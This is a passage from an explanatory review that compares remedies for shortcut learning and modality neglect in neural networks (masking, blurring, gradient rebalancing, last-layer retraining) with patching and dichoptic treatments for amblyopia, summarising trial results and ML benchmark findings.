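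### Training a second network to do the covering

MaskTune makes its masks once, after training. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, instead train a second network, which they call a lens, to alter the images while the classifier is still learning. The lens has one part that selects where to alter the image and another that paints the replacement:

altered image = A × R + (1 − A) × I

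Here, I is the original image, R is the replacement, and A is a map with values near 1 where the lens paints over the image and near 0 elsewhere.

Training adjusts the classifier network to reduce its errors and the lens network to increase them, so the lens learns to paint over whatever the classifier relies on most. If the lens could repaint everything, it would destroy the image. Müller and colleagues therefore penalise it for altering more than a set share of the image, such as 2.5%. They also keep the part that selects where to paint small, so that it can find only simple features.

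In one test of the lens, each CIFAR-10 training image had a coloured dot whose colour indicated the class. An ordinary classifier trained on these images scored 28.5% on clean images, while one trained with the lens scored 70.5%, close to the 75.1% of a classifier trained on images without dots. In a task of telling geese from pelicans, the lens raised accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1% when the shortcut was a single logo, but only from 52.4% to 61.0% when it was a watermark across the whole picture.

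The lens worked best when the free share roughly matched the size of the shortcut. With a much larger share, it painted over useful parts of the image and accuracy fell. A developer does not need to know where a shortcut is to use the method, but knowing its size helps.

#### The oscillation

Müller and colleagues noticed that training tended to cycle. Once the lens removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped relying on it. Removing the shortcut then no longer increased the classifier's errors, so the lens stopped removing it, and the classifier could go back to using it.

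Also giving the classifier an unaltered copy of each image reduced the oscillation. The classifier kept relying on the shortcut in those copies, so the lens was continually trained to remove it from the others. But this fix works by preserving the reliance that the method is supposed to remove. The classifier learns to use other features when the shortcut is absent, but may still follow it when it is present.

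The accuracy figures cannot answer this question because the test images contained no shortcuts. A harder test would use images with the wrong coloured dot, like the reversed squares in the digit experiment. Müller and colleagues also applied the lens to chest X-rays, where the classifier had focused on text and markers in the corners. With the lens, its saliency maps shifted towards the lungs, but the researchers had no set of shortcut-free X-rays to check whether its diagnoses improved.

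### Blurring instead of blanking

*FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) blurs a robot's vision in training, much as atropine blurs the fellow eye. The robot arms learn from human demonstrations, using camera images and force readings from the joints. The force readings are near zero until the arm touches something, so they predict little for much of each demonstration. As a result, ordinary training tends to produce a robot that relies on vision.

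The remedy is to blur the visual input heavily at the start of training and then gradually sharpen it. In the simplest schedule, the amount of blur at step n of N is

σ_n = σ_0 (1 − n/N)

where σ_0 is the starting amount. With extreme blur, all images look alike, and the model can tell situations apart only by force. As the blur fades, the model can add visual detail to what it has learned from force. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues applied the blur inside the network, to the numerical representation of each image, though blurring the images themselves worked about as well.

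They tested the method on four tasks: lifting a box with two arms, tipping an object upright against a fixture, placing soft fruit in a bowl and rolling dough. Most of the models did about equally well with the objects used in training. With new objects, the success rate was 21.3% with vision alone, 61.2% with vision and force, and 87.5% with vision, force and the fading blur. Adding the fading blur thus raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

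In another test, the researchers knocked the box out of the robot's grip after it had lifted it. With new boxes, the robot trained with fading blur recovered in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 16 of 30 for the robot trained on vision and force without blur. A dropped box changes the force readings at once, so a robot that uses them should recover more often.

Liu and colleagues also compared fading blur with constant blur, but only on the tipping task. Across four versions of the method, the robot succeeded in 64% of 100 trials with constant blur and 76% of 400 trials with fading blur, which was tested on four schedules. This is moderate evidence that fading helps, since each version had only 25 trials per schedule and fading and constant blur tied in one case. Constant blur may do worse because a robot that never trains on sharp images can't use the visual detail it needs.

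FACTR provides some of the better evidence for covering, because its final tests give the robot both inputs and use objects whose appearance could mislead it. The model also continues training while its vision returns, and the benefit lasts to the end of training. However, under the schedule above, the blur reaches zero only at the last step, so the model gets almost no training with perfectly clear vision. The results therefore do not show whether longer training with clear vision would bring back its reliance on vision.

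### What is hard to cover

Covering is easiest when the dominant channel is a separate input, as in the gesture and robot experiments. It is harder when the channel is a region of an image, and harder still when it has no location. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that MaskTune may fail if a shortcut changes every pixel slightly. The traces that cameras and file compression leave, described in the first section, are shortcuts of this kind.

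Language raises the same difficulty. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune only on images and left text tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, for future work. Hiding an influential word, such as "not" in "not good", can also change the correct answer. A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones, might learn to prefer long answers. Nobody can hide an answer's length and keep the rest, and cutting all answers to the same length would remove some of the content the model should score.

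An alternative is to direct a model towards the right information without hiding any of the input. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with large robot-control models, most of which take both images and written instructions. A separate network marks the parts of each image that matter for the task, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it should pick up. During fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), an extra penalty pushes the model's attention towards those parts.

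For π0.5, one of four models the researchers tested, the average success rate over eight simulated tasks rose from 41% to 71% in scenes with added irrelevant objects, and from 83% to 88% in scenes like those used in training. On a real robot, the success rate for assembling a drawer with irrelevant parts nearby rose from 30% to 67%, measured over 30 attempts each.

These are large gains for a method that covers none of the input, and they weaken the idea that a shortcut must be hidden from a model to stop the model relying on it. But unlike patching and MaskTune, the method requires somebody to know in advance where the robot should look, because Sun and colleagues trained the marking network on images in which people had labelled what was relevant.

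## The case for rebalancing both inputs instead of covering one

Patching and blanking both give the weaker channel time without competition from the stronger one. The rival view is that neglect is a fault in how the two channels interact, so treatment should keep both present and change how they compete.

### Suppression as the cause of amblyopia

Robert Hess, a vision scientist at McGill University, is a leading advocate of treating amblyopia by rebalancing both eyes instead of patching one. The American Academy of Ophthalmology quotes him as saying, "Function is not lost; it's only suppressed." In *Reasons why we might want to question the use of patching*, Hess argues that the two eyes first stop working together, the brain then suppresses one of them, and chronic suppression reduces that eye's acuity. In the usual account, the eye loses acuity first and the brain then stops using it.

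If poor acuity came first, the eyes with the worst acuity should need the least suppression, because a faint image causes little double vision. If suppression came first, stronger suppression should go with worse acuity. Hess argues that suppression came first and cites measurements in adults and children that fit this prediction. However, a large mismatch between the eyes could cause both problems, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. In the ten patched children whom Chen and colleagues studied, acuity rose over months while suppression hardly changed, which is surprising if suppression is what keeps acuity low.

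Hess also argues that doctors measure the wrong outcome. People with normal vision see only about 1.4 times finer detail with two eyes than with one. By his calculation, improving an amblyopic eye from 20/200 to 20/20, or ten lines on an eye chart, adds only about one line when both eyes are open, and only if the brain combines their images. Getting the eyes to work together could also restore stereopsis, the perception of depth from small differences between the two images, which helps with tasks such as grasping objects. He accepts that a better amblyopic eye is useful if the other eye is ever lost. He has a financial interest in the question, as an inventor on patents for amblyopia treatments licensed to Novartis, which he advises.

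### How lower contrast restores joint use

In the experiment behind dichoptic treatment, Hess, Mansouri and Thompson (2010, *A new binocular approach to the treatment of Amblyopia in adults*) showed one eye a set of dots all drifting in the same direction and the other eye a set moving at random. The viewer had to name the direction of the drift.

For someone with normal vision, it makes no difference which eye sees which dots, because the brain combines the two sets. In amblyopia, the brain suppresses what the amblyopic eye sees, so the task is easy when that eye gets the random dots and hard when it gets the drifting ones. The researchers lowered the contrast of the fellow eye's dots until both arrangements were equally hard. At that point the viewer was using both eyes, and the size of the contrast reduction measured how strong the suppression was.

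Nine adults with strabismus then practised the task for two to six weeks at a range of contrasts. By the end, the gap between the two arrangements had narrowed even at equal contrast. Acuity in the amblyopic eye improved at least slightly in all nine, and stereopsis improved in eight.

This shows that adults with amblyopia can combine the two eyes' signals under the right conditions. It is weaker evidence that reducing suppression improves acuity. The study had no control group, and the people whose suppression fell most did not gain the most acuity (the correlation was 0.1). Two of the nine participants gained acuity without improving on the dot task.

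Atropine and translucent filters also leave both eyes open, but Hess expects them to work less well than lowering the contrast of the fellow eye's image. They remove the fine detail from that image but leave the coarse detail, where he says suppression of the amblyopic eye is strong. He and his colleagues cite experiments on cats deprived of vision in one eye, which recovered better with both eyes open than with the other eye covered.

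### The games

Researchers turned this into a treatment for children by building the contrast difference into games. In one, the player fits falling blocks into gaps while wearing red and green glasses that send different parts of the picture to each eye. According to *Current Management of Amblyopia with New Technologies for Binocular Treatment*, the amblyopic eye sees the falling blocks at full contrast and the fellow eye sees the blocks already in place at lower contrast, so the child needs both eyes to play well. As long as the child succeeds, the game gradually raises the fellow eye's contrast until the two images are equal.

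PEDIG tested the game against patching in *Effect of a Binocular iPad Game vs Part-time Patching in Children* (2016). It assigned 385 children aged 5 to 12 to an hour of play or two hours of patching a day. After 16 weeks, the game group had gained 1.05 lines and the patching group 1.35. PEDIG wanted to determine whether the game was at most half a line worse, but the margin of error extended just past that limit, to 0.53 lines. The result is formally inconclusive, but it gives no reason to prefer the game.

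Only 22% of children with usable records completed more than three quarters of the prescribed play time, and the median was 46%, or about 50 hours over the whole trial. The patching group was prescribed 224 hours. The trial had no group on glasses alone, so nobody knows how much either treatment contributed, which weakens the argument that the game achieved most of the benefit in far less time. Children under seven with no previous treatment improved much more, by 2.5 lines with the game and 2.8 with the patch.

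A placebo game gives a better test of the mechanism because participants still play but don't receive the treatment. *Transformative Gamified Binocular Therapy for Unilateral Amblyopia in Young Children* describes a placebo-controlled trial of the falling-blocks game. After six weeks, participants had gained 0.6 lines with the real game and 0.7 with the placebo.

One possible explanation is that the game was dull. Its successor, Dig Rush, is an adventure game about mining for gold. In a small two-week trial, it produced a gain of 1.5 lines, compared with 0.7 for patching. PEDIG then ran two larger trials comparing Dig Rush plus glasses with glasses alone.

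*A Randomized Trial of Binocular Dig Rush Game Treatment for Amblyopia* (Holmes, Manny and colleagues, 2019) enrolled 138 children aged 7 to 12. After four weeks, the game group could read 1.3 more letters on the chart than before and the glasses group 1.7 more, where a line is five letters. The game had no benefit for stereopsis either, which is the kind of outcome Hess prefers. Almost all the children (96%) had already had other treatment, so they may have had little left to gain.

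The other trial, *A Randomized Trial of Binocular Dig Rush Game Treatment for Amblyopia* (2022), enrolled 182 children aged four to six. At four weeks, children who played the game had gained 1.1 lines, compared with 0.6 for those who only wore glasses. By eight weeks the gains were 1.3 and 1.0 lines, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the game speeds up an improvement that glasses would have produced anyway.

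Hess suggests that the treatment did poorly in the trials because children have to pay attention as well as complete the hours. This is plausible, but the tablets record only hours of use, so the trials can't test it. If the treatment works only when a child concentrates, it also loses one of its expected advantages over the patch.

### The headset

With Luminopia, the child watches television through a headset instead of playing the game, choosing from a library that held more than 700 hours of videos in an early version. The software rebalances the eyes by lowering the contrast for the fellow eye. It also covers a little of each eye's view, hiding different parts of the picture from each, so the child needs both eyes to see all of it.

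In the main trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Dichoptic Digital Therapeutic for Amblyopia* (2022), Xiao, Angjeli and colleagues enrolled 105 children aged four to seven at 21 US sites. All wore glasses, and about half also watched Luminopia for an hour a day, six days a week. After 12 weeks, the amblyopic eye had improved by 1.8 lines with Luminopia and glasses, and by 0.8 lines with glasses alone. The examiners did not know which treatment each child had received.

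The one-line difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.6 lines. The researchers stopped the trial early because a planned interim check showed success, and trials stopped this way tend to overstate the benefit. Martinez-Perez and Oliveira note that the median child completed 88% of the prescribed viewing, far more than children managed with the falling-blocks game. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared Luminopia for ages 4 to 12. Mild headaches were the most common side effect, affecting 14% of treated children and 2% of controls, according to Optometric Management.

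This is good evidence that dichoptic treatment can improve vision more than glasses alone, but not that it works better than patching. In PEDIG's five-week trial, children who wore glasses and patched for two hours a day gained 0.6 lines more than those who only wore glasses, but that trial and the dichoptic one differ too much in length to compare directly.

PEDIG is now making that comparison in a trial called ATS23. According to UC San Diego's *Dichoptic Treatment for Amblyopia in Children 4 to 7 Years of Age*, 238 children will either watch Luminopia for an hour a day, six days a week, or patch for two hours every day. The trial will test whether Luminopia is no worse than patching, within a set margin, after 26 weeks. It has not reported results. In February 2026 it was still recruiting at 73 sites, according to DecenTrialz's page of the same title. That page lists a total duration of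 182 weeks, and the Jaeb Center for Health Research's *A Randomized Trial of Dichoptic Treatment for Amblyopia in Children* (2024) dates the first protocol to April 2024, so the trial probably won't finish before late 2027.

Until then, the evidence comes from smaller trials. In *Comparative effectiveness of gamified binocular treatment versus conventional patching for amblyopia*, Chinese children gained 1.3 lines in the first month with a binocular game and 0.6 with patching, but by three months the gains were 1.7 and 1.4 lines. *Evaluation of digital binocular therapies for amblyopia after refractive adaptation* found only five randomised trials, with 225 children in all, that compared these therapies with patching in previously untreated children who had first adapted to glasses. On present evidence, a good dichoptic treatment may match patching for acuity. The trials give little support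 to the larger claim that treating the interaction between the eyes works better than covering one, though whether its gains last longer is a separate question.

### Slowing the channel that is ahead

The equivalent in machine learning is to show the model every input in full and change how fast it learns from each. The best-known method is On-the-fly Gradient Modulation with Generalisation Enhancement (OGM-GE), which Peng, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works on a network with a separate encoder (a branch that extracts features) for each modality and a final layer that adds their contributions.

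Because the contributions add, one can work out what each branch would predict alone. For a network with sound and video, the method takes the probability that each branch gives to the correct answer, sums it over a batch of training examples, and divides:

ρ = (audio branch's total) / (video branch's total)

If ρ is above 1, audio is ahead. The method then multiplies the audio encoder's updates by

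k = 1 − tanh(αρ)

and leaves the video encoder's updates alone. If video is ahead, the roles are reversed. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0.5, a modality that is twice as far ahead learns at 24% of its normal speed. Even a tiny lead cuts its speed to 54%, so when two modalities are nearly level, chance can determine which one the method slows. The "GE" part adds random noise to the updates, to replace randomness that smaller updates would remove and that can help a model cope with new data.

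In the two-weight model, slowing the strong channel's learning can balance the two channels' contributions. If the two signals always rise and fall together, multiplying the strong channel's updates by a constant k changes the ratio of its final contribution to the weak channel's from x_s² : x_w² to k x_s² : x_w². If the strong channel has twice the weak channel's signal, it normally supplies four fifths of the answer, but with k at a quarter, each channel supplies half.

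When an exact input is always available, the best solution gives a noisy input no weight. Covering the exact input during training changes that solution, while slowing learning with smaller steps only delays reaching it. In a deep network, the path training takes can affect the solution it reaches, so slowing may still help, but it is not guaranteed to reduce a model's reliance on a perfect shortcut.

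### Giving each channel its own error

Another approach is to make each channel answer the question alone as well as jointly. Each encoder gets its own small classifier, and training minimises

total loss = joint loss + audio loss + video loss

where each loss measures how wrong a set of predictions is. The video loss stays high until the video encoder has learned something, however well audio is doing. This restores the missing error much as covering would, without hiding anything from the joint prediction.

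Equal weights can waste effort on a channel that is already doing well. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* instead proposes MIMO, a method that puts the extra pressure on whichever channel is furthest behind:

total loss = joint loss + λ × max(audio gap, video gap)

A channel's gap is its current loss minus the best loss it could reach alone, and λ sets the gap's weight in the training loss. If audio learns quickly, video has the larger gap, so the added term trains the video encoder while audio continues to learn from the joint loss. Once video catches up, the added term shifts to whichever channel then has the larger gap. In practice, MIMO uses a smooth version of the maximum, which makes training easier.

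The paper tested these methods on CREMA-D, a collection of short clips of people expressing six emotions.

| Training on CREMA-D | Both inputs (%) | Audio branch (%) | Video branch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality alone | – | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary joint training | 60.3 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| OGM-GE | 74.5 | 53.8 | 47.8 |
| Separate losses, equal weights | 65.5 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| MIMO | 76.0 | 55.6 | 59.8 |

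Video is the better input on its own, but its branch barely learns in ordinary joint training. All three remedies improve the video branch. However, good branches don't guarantee a good joint prediction. The equal-weights version ends with two good branches but a mediocre joint prediction, while OGM-GE has worse branches and a much better joint prediction.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* that balancing methods improve the encoders but don't correct how much the finished model relies on each input. They measure that reliance by removing one input at a time and recording how much the output changes.

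### Should the more informative channel lead?

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDMP*, argue that training should favour whichever modality is more accurate on its own instead of aiming for balance. Their method trains a separate model on each modality to find the better one, then multiplies the updates to that modality's encoder by a constant such as 15. If the other modality would normally learn faster, the method divides its updates by the same constant. Otherwise, it speeds up both.

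They compared this with balancing methods on two datasets. In CREMA-D, video is the better input but ordinary training favours audio. In AVE, a set of ten-second videos of 28 kinds of event, audio is both better and favoured. AGM and PMR, like OGM-GE, try to correct an imbalance by reweighting, while MMPareto and MLA give each modality its own training signal.

| Method | CREMA-D (%) | AVE (%) |
|---|---|---|
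| Audio alone | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Video alone | 62.2 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary joint training | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| OGM-GE | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| AGM | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| PMR | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| MMPareto | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| MLA | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| PDMP | 80.2 | 71.3 |

The AVE results are the best evidence for rebalancing. MMPareto and MLA improved on ordinary training there, and MLA came within half a point of PDMP. OGM-GE, AGM and PMR did worse than ordinary training, presumably because they held back audio, which was rightly dominant. A defender of balance can reasonably conclude that suppressing the strong input is a mistake but helping the weak one is still worthwhile.

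Audio already led on AVE, so PDMP multiplied both encoders' updates by 15 and favoured neither. Its 5.1-point gain there therefore isn't evidence for prioritising a modality. Just raising the whole network's learning rate 15-fold recovered 3.0 of those points. Wei and colleagues trained the competing methods at the original learning rate, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

On CREMA-D, the method boosts video, the neglected channel, as a balancing method would, but goes further. The best result in a separate test came when audio contributed 0.71 times as much as video, so the finding there is that the neglected channel should contribute more than the dominant one. The 80.2% is also the best result from six settings of the constant, and the researchers split all the clips between training and testing, leaving none for choosing a setting.

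The mathematical argument for PDMP relies on a channel's ideal weight being proportional to how much information it carries about the answer, which is not true in general. A channel that is a noisy copy of another carries information about the answer, but its ideal weight is zero.

The larger problem for reducing shortcuts is that PDMP favours the channel that is most accurate on data like the training set. In the coloured digits of Dagaev and colleagues, a model trained on colour alone would score almost perfectly on such data, so PDMP would lead the developer to favour colour, which is harmful because colour is the shortcut. The method is sensible when the most accurate channel stays accurate in use.

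### Whether balancing balances anything

In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) tested balancing methods on two collections of opinion videos, CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. The model uses a speaker's words, voice and face to judge how positive the speaker is. No balancing method reliably beat ordinary joint training.

With text and video, OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.5% on MOSI and from 44.0% to 43.6% on MOSEI. The largest gain from any balancing method on either dataset was 1.2 points, and the largest loss was 7.6. Each figure is an average of five runs, and Kaffeza and colleagues think the small gains may be noise.

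They argue that these methods confuse how fast a channel fits the training data with how useful it is. To show this, they built two versions of an artificial task with a fast channel and a slow one. In the first, the fast channel was truly informative, but OGM-GE slowed it anyway, and test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. In the second, the fast channel was a shortcut that failed at test time. Slowing it was correct, but accuracy was 10.1% with or without OGM-GE.

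That last result is the most damaging in the study for efforts to reduce shortcut reliance. The slow channel still carried useful information, but strongly suppressing the shortcut did not get the model to use it. This is expected under the two-weight model, because the shortcut predicted the training answers perfectly.

Another artificial task required both channels. Only one channel held the answer on each example, and the model had to compare a clue from each to tell which one. Ordinary training reached 88% and OGM reached 76%. Neither channel was ahead, so OGM had no imbalance to correct, but it still interfered with the joint learning.

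Kaffeza and colleagues also question whether one balance is right for every example. They froze a trained model's encoders and varied only how much each modality counted. The best single balance for all of MOSI gave 79.9% accuracy, while choosing the best balance for each example gave 88.6%. That choice used the correct answers, so no real method could reach 88.6%, but the gap suggests that the right balance varies from one example to the next.

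Defenders of balance can rightly point out that text is the most informative channel in these collections, so a model that relies on it may not be neglecting much. They can also point out that the study tested PMR without its entropy regularisation.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into updates, matters more. The main comparison used Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If a balancing method shrinks all of an encoder's gradients by a steady factor, Adam largely cancels the change. Adam may therefore have cancelled much of OGM-GE's effect in those tests. Slowing a channel may still be a sound idea, but this explanation doesn't show that it is useful in practice, since Kaffeza and colleagues found that Adam generally gave better results than the simpler optimiser they tried.

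Defenders of rebalancing can also point to large gains on CREMA-D, though the scores depend heavily on the set-up. OGM-GE reached 74.5% in the MIMO paper and 64.3% in the PDMP paper. AGM scored 46.6% in the MIMO paper, well below ordinary training, and 67.2% in the PDMP paper, well above it. Because the same method can help in one set-up and hurt in another on the same clips, a lead of a few points over a rival method means little.

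Neither of the two critical studies compared balancing with modality dropout or tested whether separate losses help when the dominant channel is a shortcut. In that case, separate losses should at least give the weaker channel useful features, since the shortcut doesn't reduce that channel's own error, but the joint prediction might still not use them.

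## The case that the weaker feature is already learned and only its use must change

Covering and rebalancing both assume the model has more to learn about the neglected input, which may not be true. A network can contain a good detector for cow shapes and still label pictures by the grass, if its final layer gives the grass more weight. Changing only the final layer's weights would then be enough.

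### A network that could already recognise the bird

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made this case with Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained networks on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird's usual habitat in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They tested each network on birds against both kinds of background and against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of images.

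| Training images with a matching background | Tested with backgrounds (%) | Tested on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey test. The network in the last row scored almost as high once the background was removed, even though it did worse than guessing on its worst group.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they could probably detect birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which served as the shortcut, and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% right on their worst group of test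 images, where the two halves indicated different labels.

The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using images in which the digit did not predict the answer. Blacking out the digit would have biased the test, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. The classifier could identify the bottom picture accurately when it showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart. If the shortcut failed in even 1% of the network's training images, the classifier could identify the vehicles too, almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

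### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually scores each possible answer with a weighted sum:

score = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + … + v_n h_n

The h's are features that the earlier layers compute from the input, and the v's are the weights that determine how much each feature counts. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), changes only the weights:

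1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the answer, such as equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples.

The background doesn't help predict the label in the balanced set, so training should give it little weight in the new layer. The researchers also penalise large weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero, and they average the results of ten fits to different balanced samples.

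They tested DFR on four standard datasets. CelebA is the hair-colour task from the section on covering inputs in training. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a shortcut. In CivilComments, it labels online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead it.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary (%) | Worst group, DFR (%) | Average, ordinary (%) | Average, DFR (%) |
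|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fall because the shortcut is right for most examples, and DFR makes the model rely on it less. On the worst groups, DFR came within three points of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. DFR's CelebA score is about ten points above MaskTune's, but MaskTune used no group labels.

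*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) suggests why such a small change can work. In its artificial tasks, one set of neurons learned the shortcut and another learned the feature that determined the answer. Retraining the last layer, as DFR does, helped mainly by shrinking the weights attached to the shortcut neurons. Those neurons remained, so DFR reduces the model's use of the shortcut without erasing the learned shortcut feature.

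### How much depends on the balanced data

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even if the retraining data are as unbalanced as the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original data.

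They argue that the earlier successes came from hidden balancing. One method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, retrains on ordinary data but gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct answer and γ sets the strength. (The method also adjusts for the size of each class.) With γ at 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. A network that relies on grass will do badly on cows at the beach, so those pictures gain weight even though nobody has labelled them as exceptions.

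The same experiments support the idea that the features are already learned. Retraining the last layer at a given balance produced worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained at that balance, especially on CivilComments. If unbalanced training had ruined the features, the retrained networks should have done much worse. The MultiNLI results are less encouraging, because in a separate comparison at the dataset's normal group sizes, ordinary training did better than every version of last-layer retraining.

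The last layer can also only use the features that earlier layers pass to it. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, but training a whole network on those images raises it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

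Sometimes a network detects a feature in its middle layers and then discards it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on features from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This still changes how the model uses its features, but it shows that a poor result from the last layer does not prove a feature is missing.

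### Evidence that the weaker feature can be lost

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give the main evidence that leaving a feature unused can damage a network's representation of it. They trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. They then froze the networks and measured how well a simple classifier could identify each feature from the internal layers. The classifier identified colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately. In some layers, it identified shape less accurately than it did from an untrained network, so training had suppressed a fully predictive feature.

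The untrained network is an important comparison because even random layers preserve a lot of information. In another of their tests, a simple classifier identified shapes and textures from an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Being able to read a feature from a network therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this separately with their two-part images and concluded that training had taught the networks something about the harder picture.

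Hermann and Lampinen also tested a case where neither feature predicted the label perfectly. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string held an easy feature, and the other half held a hard one that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time. The researchers could reliably read the hard feature from the network only when the network was using it, and more powerful classifiers did little better. The better feature suffered even though the shortcut had many exceptions, but with only 256 training examples, the network could perhaps memorise those exceptions.

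#### Damage to the features and damage to their use

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) estimated how much of the harm from shortcuts occurs in each part of a network. They trained networks in parallel on clean images and on images with a shortcut, while making the networks share some layers. In the more severe version, 127 of every 128 images came from a set in which the shortcut always matched the label.

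They conclude that early layers mostly learn the shortcut and later layers mostly forget the useful features. But most of this "forgetting" is in the last layer, which only weighs the features that earlier layers compute. Training that layer on clean images and the rest of the network on shortcut images recovered 67% to 88% of the lost accuracy, across four kinds of pretrained network on three datasets. DFR can in principle repair this part of the damage, while the remaining 12% to 33% reflects worse features.

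The remainder can still be large. One pretrained network misclassified 2.1% of Waterbirds images after clean training and 18.2% after shortcut training. A clean last layer would reduce the 18.2% to about 7%. A network trained from scratch on small photographs with a digit stamped in the corner had an error rate of 7.0% after clean training and 48.4% after shortcut training, and a clean last layer would reduce the 48.4% to about 18%.

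The reverse experiment supports covering. When the earlier layers trained on clean images and only the last layer trained on shortcut images, the network kept using the right features on two of the three datasets, and almost none of the damage occurred. This suggests that keeping a shortcut away while features form can protect a model well, at least if those features don't change afterwards.

#### The XOR theorem

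LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can keep a network from learning the right feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct answer is

y = −x_1 x_2

The answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither number alone helps predict the answer. The third number, x_3, is the shortcut, and it equals the answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

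They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns x_3 first. As d grows, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As in the two-weight model, the shortcut removes most of the error before the network has learned the other feature. Here, this happens because the weights on x_3 grow exponentially.

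The theorem has narrow assumptions. The network starts with small weights and sees fresh examples at every step, and exceptions must become rarer as the inputs get longer, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. The theorem covers only a limited amount of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

In simulations with a constant and large enough share of exceptions, the network did eventually learn XOR. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut, which LaBonte and Muthukumar take as support for DFR. In a simplified version of their equations, the XOR feature grows at a rate proportional to

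2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% therefore makes the network learn XOR about 29 times more slowly. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that networks learned the right feature later when the shortcut was simpler and more reliable, though their networks still learned it fully when only 1% of examples were exceptions.

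### When to retrain the last layer and when to train the features

To choose a remedy, a developer can fit a simple classifier to the frozen features, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. If the classifier does about as well as a model trained without the shortcut, retraining the last layer should be enough. If it does much worse, the features need more training. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that many models fall between these two cases.

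The two-weight model shows why exceptions matter so much. Suppose the answer y is +1 or −1, the weaker feature always equals y, and the shortcut s equals y except in a fraction λ of the examples. The best prediction from the shortcut alone is (1 − 2λ)s. Once the model has learned this, the average update to the weaker feature's weight is proportional to

1 − (1 − 2λ)² = 4λ(1 − λ)

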